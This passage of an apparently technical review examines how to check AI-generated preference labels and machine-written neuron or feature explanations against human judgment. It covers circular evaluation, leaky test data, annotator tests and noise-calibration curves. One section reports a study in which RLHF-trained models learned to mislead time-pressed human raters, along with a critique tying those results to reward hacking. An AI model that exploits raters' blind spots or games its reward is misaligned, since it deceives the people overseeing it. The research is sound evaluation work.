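Preference leakage makes the comparison less clear, because GPT-4 judged both students and the rival had imitated GPT-4's text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitating the judge's text produced more than four times as much leakage as training on its preference labels, so the evaluation may have favoured imitation. The comparison still supports the conclusion that, by GPT-4's standards, its labels added little once it had also written the examples. An independent evaluator, preferably human, would have to confirm that imitation is as good as AI feedback.

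In Metcalf and colleagues' first round, human labels did better even though the circular evaluation favoured the program's labels, so that result is fairly reliable. The program's labels later did better on the standing task, but that result is less reliable because a circular evaluation would tend to produce it. It shows only that those labels were better at teaching the built-in reward.

Plesner and colleagues used the same three reference models to measure both the labellers' agreement and the students' final scores. The two measurements used different questions, which rules out the simplest kind of contamination, but the researchers acknowledge that the reference models may still share biases. Such biases should, if anything, strengthen the link between agreement and scores, because a labeller with the same biases would agree with the reference models more often and also train students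 to produce answers that fit those biases. The link was still weak, so the finding that agreement doesn't reliably rank the better labellers holds, at least for agreement with these three models. The students' scores are less secure as evidence of good medical or legal advice, since experts didn't grade the students' answers.

Tao and Li's evaluation is less circular. The reward model that scored their students matched human preferences on most of the pairs where the small labeller's choices differed from them, so it is hard to attribute the labeller's success entirely to preferences it shares with the reward model. GPT-4's judgments were split nearly evenly, so two quite different evaluators support a tie. Neither is human, however, so the tie is evidence of how useful the labels are by two models' standards.

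Lee and colleagues' results hold up best because the model judge could influence only which saved version of the student people saw, not how they voted. A bad choice would have lowered the student's win rate. The win rates therefore reflect human preferences, and the main remaining doubt is whether those preferences were a good guide to quality.

### Raters misled by trained students

Human evaluation keeps the labeller's own preferences out of the score, but a student can also learn to exploit people's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on this with two tasks, programming and answering questions about long passages. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, and the researchers checked their decisions against known answers.

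After RLHF, people approved of more outputs, but the outputs weren't necessarily correct more often. People also became worse at judging them.

| Task and reward used in training | People's error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. In many of the new errors, people accepted a wrong output, sometimes with complete confidence. If these figures are right, a developer who looked only at human approval would have concluded there was progress when there was little or none.

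Students trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that those trained with the ordinary reward had learned to exploit its flaws.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a student earns reward without doing the task properly. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

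The published error rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because they may describe what happens when the reward is badly broken. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one experiment, and they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive exists because raters who can't detect an error in the time they have will approve a fluent wrong answer as readily as a correct one. It is less clear how often student models trained in the usual way learn to mislead raters.

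Raters' limits also affect what "human judgment" means. A labeller might match what people decide in three minutes but not what they would decide after an hour with the source. A student trained on its labels could then win with hurried raters, and its score would be real evidence of agreement with hurried judgment. To test whether the student also agrees with careful judgment, a developer could have some raters check the same answers slowly, using the source or an answer key, and see whether the student keeps its lead.

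## Machine-written explanations of model internals

People can't check a description of a neuron as directly as a preference label, which they can check by reading the two responses. Researchers therefore usually judge the description by how well a second model can use it, and this is often the only evidence available.

### From activations to a score

A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token that a language model reads. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual way of describing neurons automatically in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023):

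1. The labeller reads passages on which the neuron is very active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description, such as "words about baking".
2. A simulator reads the description and some passages without activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

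If a is a token's real activation, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Suppose the real activations on "She baked bread before work" are 0, 6, 9, 0 and 0. A simulator given the description "words about baking" might predict 0, 8, 8, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Given "everyday activities", it might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8, which gives a correlation of zero even though it correctly predicted a high activation on "baked".

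Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe and simulate the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and the scores were mostly low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used 400 of these neurons from OpenAI's published data. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of only 0.160 with the neurons' real activations.

Much of the later work describes features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that re-expresses a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Because there can be millions of features, they often use two cheaper scores that don't require a prediction for every token. In detection, a model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the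 marked tokens fit the description. One way to score these decisions is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected)

A model that guesses, or that accepts everything, gets 0.5.

### True of the network or convincing to people

An explanation can be true of the network without seeming right or useful to people, and vice versa. Agreement with human judgment shows only what people think of the explanation. A simulation score is mainly evidence about the network, but incomplete evidence, because it tests when a neuron is active and not how that activity affects the model's output. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues (2023) showing that a description can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role.

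People can also approve of the wrong explanation. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that answers B when the correct answer is A. An explanation that argues for A will score well on similarity to human explanations, but it can't explain why the model answered B.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, separately measured the truth, human agreement and usefulness of explanations that highlighted parts of the input to two text classifiers. Some explanations highlighted single words, while others linked phrases in one text, such as a claim, to phrases in another, such as the evidence for it. The linked phrases overlapped more with human annotators' highlights and gave a second model the most help in predicting the classifier's answers.

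Here, the kind of explanation closest to people's own was also the most useful to a student, which gives some support for inferring one from the other. But that kind was not the most faithful on every test. Linked phrases did best when the classifier was given only the highlighted text and the researchers checked whether its answer stayed the same. Single words did best when the researchers removed the highlighted text and checked whether the answer changed.

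### Explanations that give away the answer

Pruthi and colleagues (2022) value an explanation by how much it helps a student imitate another model. They train one student with explanations and another without, then compare how often each matches the model's answers:

value of the explanations = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

The students see explanations only in training, so an explanation can't give them the answer to a test question. Sun and colleagues use a similar difference but also supply explanations during the test. They consider this safe because a highlight adds no new text to the input, though the choice of what to highlight could hint at the answer.

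Written explanations carry a bigger risk. Hase and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone could predict the answer from this explanation without learning why the model preferred it to "passing out".

Their leakage-adjusted score controls for this. A simulator tries to predict the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, the example counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate how much the explanation improves on the question alone, separately for the leaking and non-leaking examples:

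adjusted score = ½ × (improvement on leaking examples + improvement on non-leaking examples)

Suppose 90% of explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 98%. The other 10% are confusing and lower it from 60% to 40%. The simulator's overall accuracy with explanations is about 92%, which looks excellent, but the adjusted score averages the two changes equally and is only (28 − 20)/2 = 4 points.

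This adjustment changed the ranking in their experiment on multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that argues for every option before choosing | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that explains its answer after choosing | 92.3% | −1.3 |

By raw accuracy, the model that explained itself afterwards did better than people. After the adjustment, its explanations gave no measurable help.

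The adjusted score also has a weakness, because it weights both groups equally regardless of size. In the other dataset, about 97% of people's explanations leaked the answer, so half the adjusted score came from the remaining roughly 3% of examples.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A simulator can also score well, or at least answer confidently, by doing a different task from the one it was given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's output. The simplest prompts named only the task and the possible classes. Others contained an explanation of the classifier, examples of its predictions, or both. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that ignored it and always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time.

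This is roughly what happened with IMDB film reviews, where the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. When the prompt contained only the class names, or the names and a general explanation of the classifier, all four simulators matched the true label more than 90% of the time. But they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, whichever prompt they had.

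Explanations made little difference on the other datasets either. The best kind of explanation raised agreement with the classifier by about one to three percentage points for three of the simulators, and the fourth did worse with explanations. In one test, the simulator had to predict whether the classifier would call someone a dentist, physician or surgeon. One method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed only "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered its scores.

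Researchers can try to stop this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't answer from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations that leak the real names. They tested a fake explanation that only matched each label to its class name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

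The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use extended reasoning, so stronger models might follow the explanations better. Language models can also do the tasks in these tests without explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Predicting a neuron's activations without an explanation should be harder, because a simulator can't infer from general knowledge which words activate a particular neuron. However, the way researchers build the test can reveal those words.

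### Clues in the test data

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores feature descriptions and their scores. Chen examined its fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. The website had cut each example of an active feature to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the ninth token. A rule that accepted an example whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

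Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code and had to guess which version to use. If the marks on the false cases fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models. But another rule scored 0.969 by only counting the marks, so its score didn't depend on their positions.

OpenAI's simulation data contains a different clue: each neuron's five most activating passages come first in the file. Predicting full activity on those five passages and none on the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't use the clue because it never saw the passages' order. The comparison still reflects poorly on GPT-4's simulations, since GPT-4 had read the descriptions.

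The language models didn't necessarily use the clues that a rule could use. Three of them judged a few fuzzing cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer. Each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 true cases where that token was unmarked and rejected all 5 false cases where it was marked. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the models mostly didn't follow this clue. A simulator also ranked 49 features fairly similarly with and without the position clue (rank correlation 0.73). The size of a score is therefore weak evidence about a description, but the order of the scores may still be informative.

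Chen also has good evidence that the descriptions are informative. When the passages began at random points, so that position no longer helped, the commercial model Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. A simulator could not get this advantage without using the descriptions.

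A high score for a feature's description doesn't show that the feature matters to anything the model has learned to do. Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), found that features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also score well. This is probably because the input is still ordinary text. A feature of a random network may happen to respond to the word "bread", and "the word bread" is then an accurate description that predicts its activity.

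### Scores that change when the description doesn't

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports five nearly identical descriptions of one feature of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each description was written from a different random draw of example passages. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score was 0.650 every time. The researchers, who changed one part of the scoring process at a time, attribute the differences in simulation scores to the test passages.

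The average simulation score over about 240 features also moved from −0.124 on one draw to 0.522 on another. Random error in individual features would largely cancel out in that average, so something must have shifted most of the scores in the same direction. With the published prompt, the simulator also predicts only one number per passage, while in Bills and colleagues' method it predicts one per token. A correlation based on so few numbers is less stable, so the original method may vary less.

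Rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change its score. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when each feature keeps its score across wordings and close to 0 when it doesn't. The correlation on the two models was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing, so fuzzing scores depended heavily on wording. Gemini Flash both reworded and scored the descriptions, which may have made the scores look more stable than they would with another model's wording.

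The random draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for only 2% or 3%. A researcher who compared the scores of two SAEs on one draw each could easily mistake a lucky draw for a better method.

### Labellers trained on simulator scores

A developer can use a simulator's scores to train a labeller to write higher-scoring descriptions. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce did this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), fine-tuning an open model on descriptions that had scored well in simulation. The labeller learns to write whatever the simulator scores highly, so scoring it with the same simulator is another case of circular evaluation.

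Hase and colleagues had tried a version for explanations of answers, with a penalty for leakage. The reward was:

reward = α × P(answer, given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer, given explanation only)

P is the probability that the simulator assigns to the model's answer, and α sets the balance between helping the simulator and not giving the answer away. The researchers tried two ways of training on this objective. The more stable one reduced leakage, in one case from 85.6% to 75.2% of explanations. It raised the adjusted score in three of four comparisons, but only one change was statistically significant, from −15.8 to −10.1, and those explanations still made the simulator worse. The other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable, and one adjusted score fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

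A high score from a trained simulator can also be weak evidence that the descriptions are good, because the simulator can learn to predict activations without them. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages, using the descriptions of 360 features. On 100 new features, its average correlation was 0.526. An identical model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. On passages cut at random points, the correlation of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

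Giving that model another feature's description cut its score by 69%, which shows that it did use the descriptions. But most of the 0.526 score was available from token positions, so the whole score can't be credited to the descriptions.

### Explanations that guide an edit

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone change a model in a predictable way. Marks and colleagues introduced one such test, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). They trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together, so it could rely on gender. A person then looked at what activated each feature that influenced the classifier and switched off those they judged to be about gender. Afterwards, the classifier was much better at recognizing professions in biographies where gender was no longer a clue.

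SHIFT tests whether a feature has a causal role, which simulation misses, since switching off a feature changes the output only if it has one. Machine-written descriptions could replace the person's inspection, and a wrong description would then lead to a bad edit. The test is fairly lenient, though, because a description only has to separate gender from medicine or teaching, and it could be wrong about the details without affecting the result.

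SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), automates the procedure. In its standard form, it selects features by their measured effect on a classifier for the unwanted signal, so nobody has to interpret them. This makes the test easy to run and repeat. A good result shows that the SAE has separated gender from profession, but not that any description of its features is correct, because the test doesn't use descriptions.

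### Comparisons with people

Bills and colleagues checked their simulation scores against people by scoring human-written descriptions, which did better than GPT-4's but still poorly. They also asked people to compare descriptions of the same neuron. People tended to prefer the description with the higher score, more consistently when the gap was large. These preferences are direct evidence that the scores reflect human judgment to some extent. But people were judging whether a description fitted example passages, so their agreement with the scores is weaker evidence that the description was true of the network.

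Hase and colleagues tested their simulator by making the same kind of predictions themselves. Three of them made 1,800 predictions on 600 examples. For each prediction they saw the question, the explanation or both, and no one saw the same example twice. Their results matched the simulator's on whether the explanation leaked the answer for 468 of the 600 examples (78%), with a kappa of about 0.50.

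Agreement about whether the explanation helped was much weaker. The explanation had the same effect (helped, hurt or made no difference) on the people and the simulator in 351 examples, or 58.5%. Explanations usually made no difference, so chance alone would produce about 49% agreement, and kappa is only 0.18. Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, 50 also helped the people and 104 made no difference to them, often because people could already predict the answer from the question alone. The researchers call the relationship moderate, based on a rank correlation of 0.29, but it is too weak for the simulator's result on a single explanation to replace a person's.

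They also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers, on a 1-to-5 scale. If people valued what the adjusted score measures, they would give the highest ratings to explanations that helped the simulator. But for leaking explanations of the common-sense questions, the average rating was 2.58 when the explanation helped, 2.65 when it made no difference and 2.39 when it hurt. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, so the adjustment discounts something these raters seemed to like. An explanation can help people predict a model without pleasing them, so a developer who wants "human agreement" has to decide whether to measure how well people predict the model or how highly they rate the explanations.

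The closest comparison between trained models and people comes from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022). They trained models on the same information that people would see, then asked both the same kinds of questions about a classifier. The explanations were numerical scores rather than written descriptions. Three methods, LIME, SHAP and GAM, scored how much each input contributed to the output. Twenty people worked with each kind of explanation, and each person answered 15 test questions after practicing with feedback.

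| Question | Explanation | Trained model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise if one input rose? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between the trained models carried over to people. On each question, the explanations that took the model to nearly 100% were the only ones that helped people do clearly better than guessing. Small differences did not reliably carry over. On the question about raising an input, the trained model scored nearly five points higher with SHAP than with no explanation, but people scored seven points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

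People's accuracy levels didn't match the model's. People given a SHAP explanation that let a model answer perfectly were still wrong a third of the time. Chen and colleagues intend the method to help choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests, and their results support that use. A trained model can exploit any regularity in an explanation, including ones people wouldn't notice, so only a test with people can show whether an explanation that helps the model also helps them. An explanation that doesn't help the model probably won't help people either, unless they have knowledge of the subject that the model lacks.

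## Tests that can show agreement

The most direct test of whether machine labels agree with human labels is to have people label the same pairs. Inferring agreement from a student model's score takes more work, because each premise must be tested in a separate experiment.

### Asking people to relabel a sample

A good test starts with a random sample of the training pairs, say 300. At least three people judge each pair without seeing the machine's label or one another's. The developer then uses these same pairs to calculate how often the machine's label matches a person's and how often two people's labels match.

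Hiding the machine's label matters because people tend to go along with a label they are shown. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response as the person's choice. Participants failed to notice on 91% of these trials, and some praised the response they had just rejected. People who only review a machine's labels would probably approve many they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

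Wu takes participants' acceptance of swapped choices as a sign that human preferences are unstable. That alone doesn't show instability, since a person can accept a false record of a choice and still choose the same way next time. But the participants also matched the dataset's existing human labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Showing some pairs to the same person twice, a few days apart, would measure how much disagreement comes from people changing their minds.

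### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the agreement is high enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose that an AI labeller should represent a group of human annotators about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three annotators. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the labeller better matches the others. Suppose two people prefer response A, one prefers B, and the labeller prefers A. With the person who chose B set aside, the labeller matches both of the others and that person matches neither, so the labeller wins the item. An item counts as 1 if the person wins, −1 if the labeller wins and 0 for a tie. The statistic is:

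t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

Here d is the average over n items, s is the standard deviation, and ε is an allowance for the lower cost of machine labels. A strongly negative t means the labeller is better than the annotator, or worse by less than ε. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for multiple tests. The labeller passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

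The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 pairs the person wins 20, the labeller wins 15 and the rest are ties. Then d is 0.05 and s is about 0.59. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.8 and the labeller fails against this person, but with ε at 0.2, t is −2.5 and it passes. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more, so a labeller can pass against experts while doing somewhat worse than they do. The test usually needs 50 to 100 items when ε is 0.2 and 100 to 150 when it is 0.1.

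Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, but it had only about two annotators per item, so the test had little power there.

A model can pass the test with a low rate of agreement. In one dataset, people sorted word pairs into 16 kinds of relation and agreed with one another only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed, though it matched the majority label on 38% of items. Results can also depend on the category. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. Developers should therefore report the raw agreement rates as well as the test results, and run the test separately for each category that matters.

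The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the machine's, and measures how much disagreement within the trio rises. By default, the test allows a relative increase of 10%. Because the machine's label is in two of the three comparisons within each trio, the machine can disagree with people roughly 15% more often than they disagree with each other and still pass. If people disagree on 30% of pairs, the machine can disagree with them on about 34.5%.

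Around 100 items were often enough. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed with the best of five prompts. So even in late 2026, a developer can't assume that a model will pass. Omar and colleagues also warn that a labeller can pass without representing a smaller group of annotators.

### Calibrating the student's score

A developer who has only a student's score needs to know how far it would have fallen with worse labels. One way to find out is to take a dataset with human labels, flip a known share of them at random, train a student on each version in the same way, and plot the scores. Here is an invented example:

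| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's win rate | 72% | 71% | 70% | 67% | 60% | 50% |

A mediocre win rate can give a more precise estimate of how often machine labels match human ones than a good win rate can. Suppose a student trained on machine labels wins 70% of comparisons, give or take two points. A win rate of 72% corresponds to no flipped labels and 68% to about 27% flipped, so the labels could match the human ones anywhere from 73% to 100% of the time. With a win rate of 60% and the same margin, the range would narrow to between 58% and 63%, because the win rate falls faster there as more labels are flipped.

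Real curves can have this shape. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) trained students on summaries and dialogue, using a large reward model in place of people. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Students still beat the SFT model when 45% of labels were wrong, but not when 50% were.

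The curve is different for other tasks. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses with 20% to 30% noise and no safe threshold. The loss also depends on whether the noise affects whole groups of answers or individual answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A developer therefore has to draw the curve for the same task, student and training recipe, and repeat the runs, as Gao and colleagues did five to ten times.

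This method requires thousands of human labels, and anyone who has them could run the labeller on the same pairs and count the matches. The curve is more useful for interpreting scores on similar data without human labels, or for finding out that a test is too easy to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

Label errors may show up in the reward model before they show up in the student. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, and had halved by the time 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger reward model, the gap halved at 33%. The scores of the highest-scoring responses gave no sign of the errors. With half the labels flipped, these scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, even though picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses was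 no better than picking at random.

### Errors that random flips don't imitate

A curve based on random flips can be badly wrong for a labeller whose errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter student with DPO on chat data. They flipped labels either at random or by length, to favour shorter responses, and measured how often the student ranked test pairs as people had.

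| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. A developer who saw 51.7% accuracy and compared it with the results for random flips would conclude that nearly half the labels were wrong. The small rise between 10% and 20% suggests that single runs vary by a few points. A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels did better than DPO when labels were flipped at random, but its accuracy fell to 44.9%, below chance, when 40% were flipped by length.

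The random curve can also overstate how well labels match human judgment. The labels from Tao and Li's small labeller differed from human labels on 39% of pairs, yet a student trained on them scored as well as one trained on human labels. On a random curve, that score would suggest almost perfect agreement.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematically shifting the ratings in a training set had little effect on a reward model, presumably because most responses stayed in the same order. Errors do harm when they reverse comparisons, and the amount of harm depends on which comparisons they reverse. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is surprising because Tao and Li's labeller erred mostly on close pairs and did little harm. One possible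 reason is that Wu reversed every close pair, which teaches the opposite preference, while a weak labeller may be closer to guessing on them.

The relabelled sample is the best guide to which error patterns to test. If it shows that the labeller overrates long answers or mislabels safe help, the developer can add the same errors to human-labelled data at several rates and plot a separate curve for each type of error.

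### Training only on the disagreements

Preference labels have two values, so a machine label and a human label that differ are opposites. A developer can collect the answer pairs where the two labels differ, train one student model on the machine labels and another on the human labels, and have new people compare the two models' answers blind.

The contrast between students is sharpest when they train only on the pairs where the human and AI labels disagree, because they then have no labels in common. With DPO, the first training step pushes them in exactly opposite directions. About 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference between these students. If the labels match on 80% of pairs, students trained on the full sets learn from mostly identical labels, and the difference between them may be too small to detect.

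If the raters prefer the student trained on human labels, the machine was probably wrong where it disagreed with those labels, at least by the raters' standards. If they prefer the student trained on the machine's labels, the original annotators probably made more of the mistakes. Tao and Li did half of this test by training a student on the machine's labels for the pairs where it disagreed with the humans. The full test would also train a student on the human labels for those pairs and have people, instead of a reward model, compare the two students.

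The result is harder to interpret when the human labels contain errors, because those errors are concentrated among the disagreements. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and that people mislabel 15% of pairs and the machine mislabels 20%, independently. The labels then differ on 29% of pairs (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), and the human label is right on only 59% of those. If the machine also mislabeled 15%, the human and machine labels would each be right on half the disagreements. The students would then probably tie, even though both sets of labels were 85% correct overall.

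The test can show which set of labels new raters prefer where the two sets differ, but not how good either set is overall. It also misses errors that both sets share, which make up 3% of all pairs in the first example. If the new raters have the same weakness as the annotators, such as a liking for long answers, they will favour the human labels even where the machine was right. If they prefer the machine's labels, this shows that those labels are better by the new raters' standards, which may be what the developer wanted to know, but it doesn't raise the machine's agreement with the original labels.

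Having new people relabel the disputed pairs is cheaper than training the two students as a way to find out which labels were right. Training the students can also help show whether the difference matters in practice.

### Controls for other explanations

The remaining premises are that the student learned from the verdicts, that the evaluator is independent, and that nothing else explains the score. A developer can test them by repeating the experiment with one thing changed and checking whether the main student still has its advantage.

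| Control | What it would mean if the advantage disappeared |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The verdicts contributed little |
| Labels that always favour the longer response | A preference for length could explain the result |
| SFT on the same text | The student gained from reading better responses |
| Students from other model families | The gain depended on one kind of student |
| An evaluator unrelated to the labeller | The original evaluator shared the labeller's tastes |

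A plain shuffle also removes any preference for length or for the stronger writer, while a stricter shuffle keeps those preferences and removes only the rest. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a study of what student models learn from a teacher model's choices, uses both. Its strict control matches the teacher's overall mix of chosen words and the difficulty of the prompts, but differs from the teacher on half the decisions.

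A developer could shuffle preference labels only among pairs with a similar length gap and the same two writers. If the labeller chose the longer response in 65% of pairs, the shuffled labels would also favour the longer response in 65% of pairs, so any advantage from training on the real labels would have to come from something else. For labels that are scores, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that random scores don't reproduce the ties and spread of real ones. Shuffling the real scores among comparable answers to the same prompt preserves both, which matters because the spread of rewards affects how fast a student learns.

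A single shuffle can give an unusual result by chance, so it is better to run several. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted training responses by human preference, then randomly reassigned the weights ten times in each of four settings. In every setting, the real weights moved the student further towards the preferred responses than any of the reassignments did. If the real weights carried no information, they would rank first out of eleven in all four settings about once in 15,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the student learned from the preferences, though not that the preferences were right.

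Students trained on shuffled labels can still change in ways that raise their scores. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped. A student trained with such a reward model might win by writing longer answers. The length-only control helps to detect this.

The text control works best when every student has been trained on the same text. In one experiment in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, all the DPO students started from one SFT model, which had already been trained to imitate every response in the training pairs. Differences in the text they had seen therefore couldn't explain any difference between students trained on real labels and those trained on random ones. This precaution is sensible because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality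 of the preferred response matters more than the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses.

A test needs student models from at least two families because theory doesn't reliably predict how a student will react to bad labels. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at an error rate where the standard analysis predicts only slower learning. The best evaluators are people who supplied none of the labels. A judge model from an unrelated company is a cheaper second choice.

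### Correcting machine verdicts with a few human ones

A developer with many machine verdicts and a few human ones can use the human ones to estimate the machine's bias and remove it. Prediction-powered inference does this for an average:

corrected average = machine average on all items + average of (human − machine) on items with both

Suppose a student wins 70% of 10,000 comparisons according to a judge's labels. On 300 other comparisons, the student's win rate is 72% with the judge's labels and 64% with human labels. The judge's rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 62%.

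This correction removes the bias but may not add precision. If the judge and the people disagreed on 26% of the 300 comparisons, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the people's 64% alone. A refined version takes a weighted average of these two estimates. Here it gives about 63%, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 10,000 machine verdicts added about as much precision as 60 more human verdicts would have.

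Another correction comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges:

corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a win rate, p is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the student. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the student when people do, and specificity is how often it picks the baseline when people do. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and p is 0.6, the corrected win rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, so the judge's errors account for the student's entire apparent lead.

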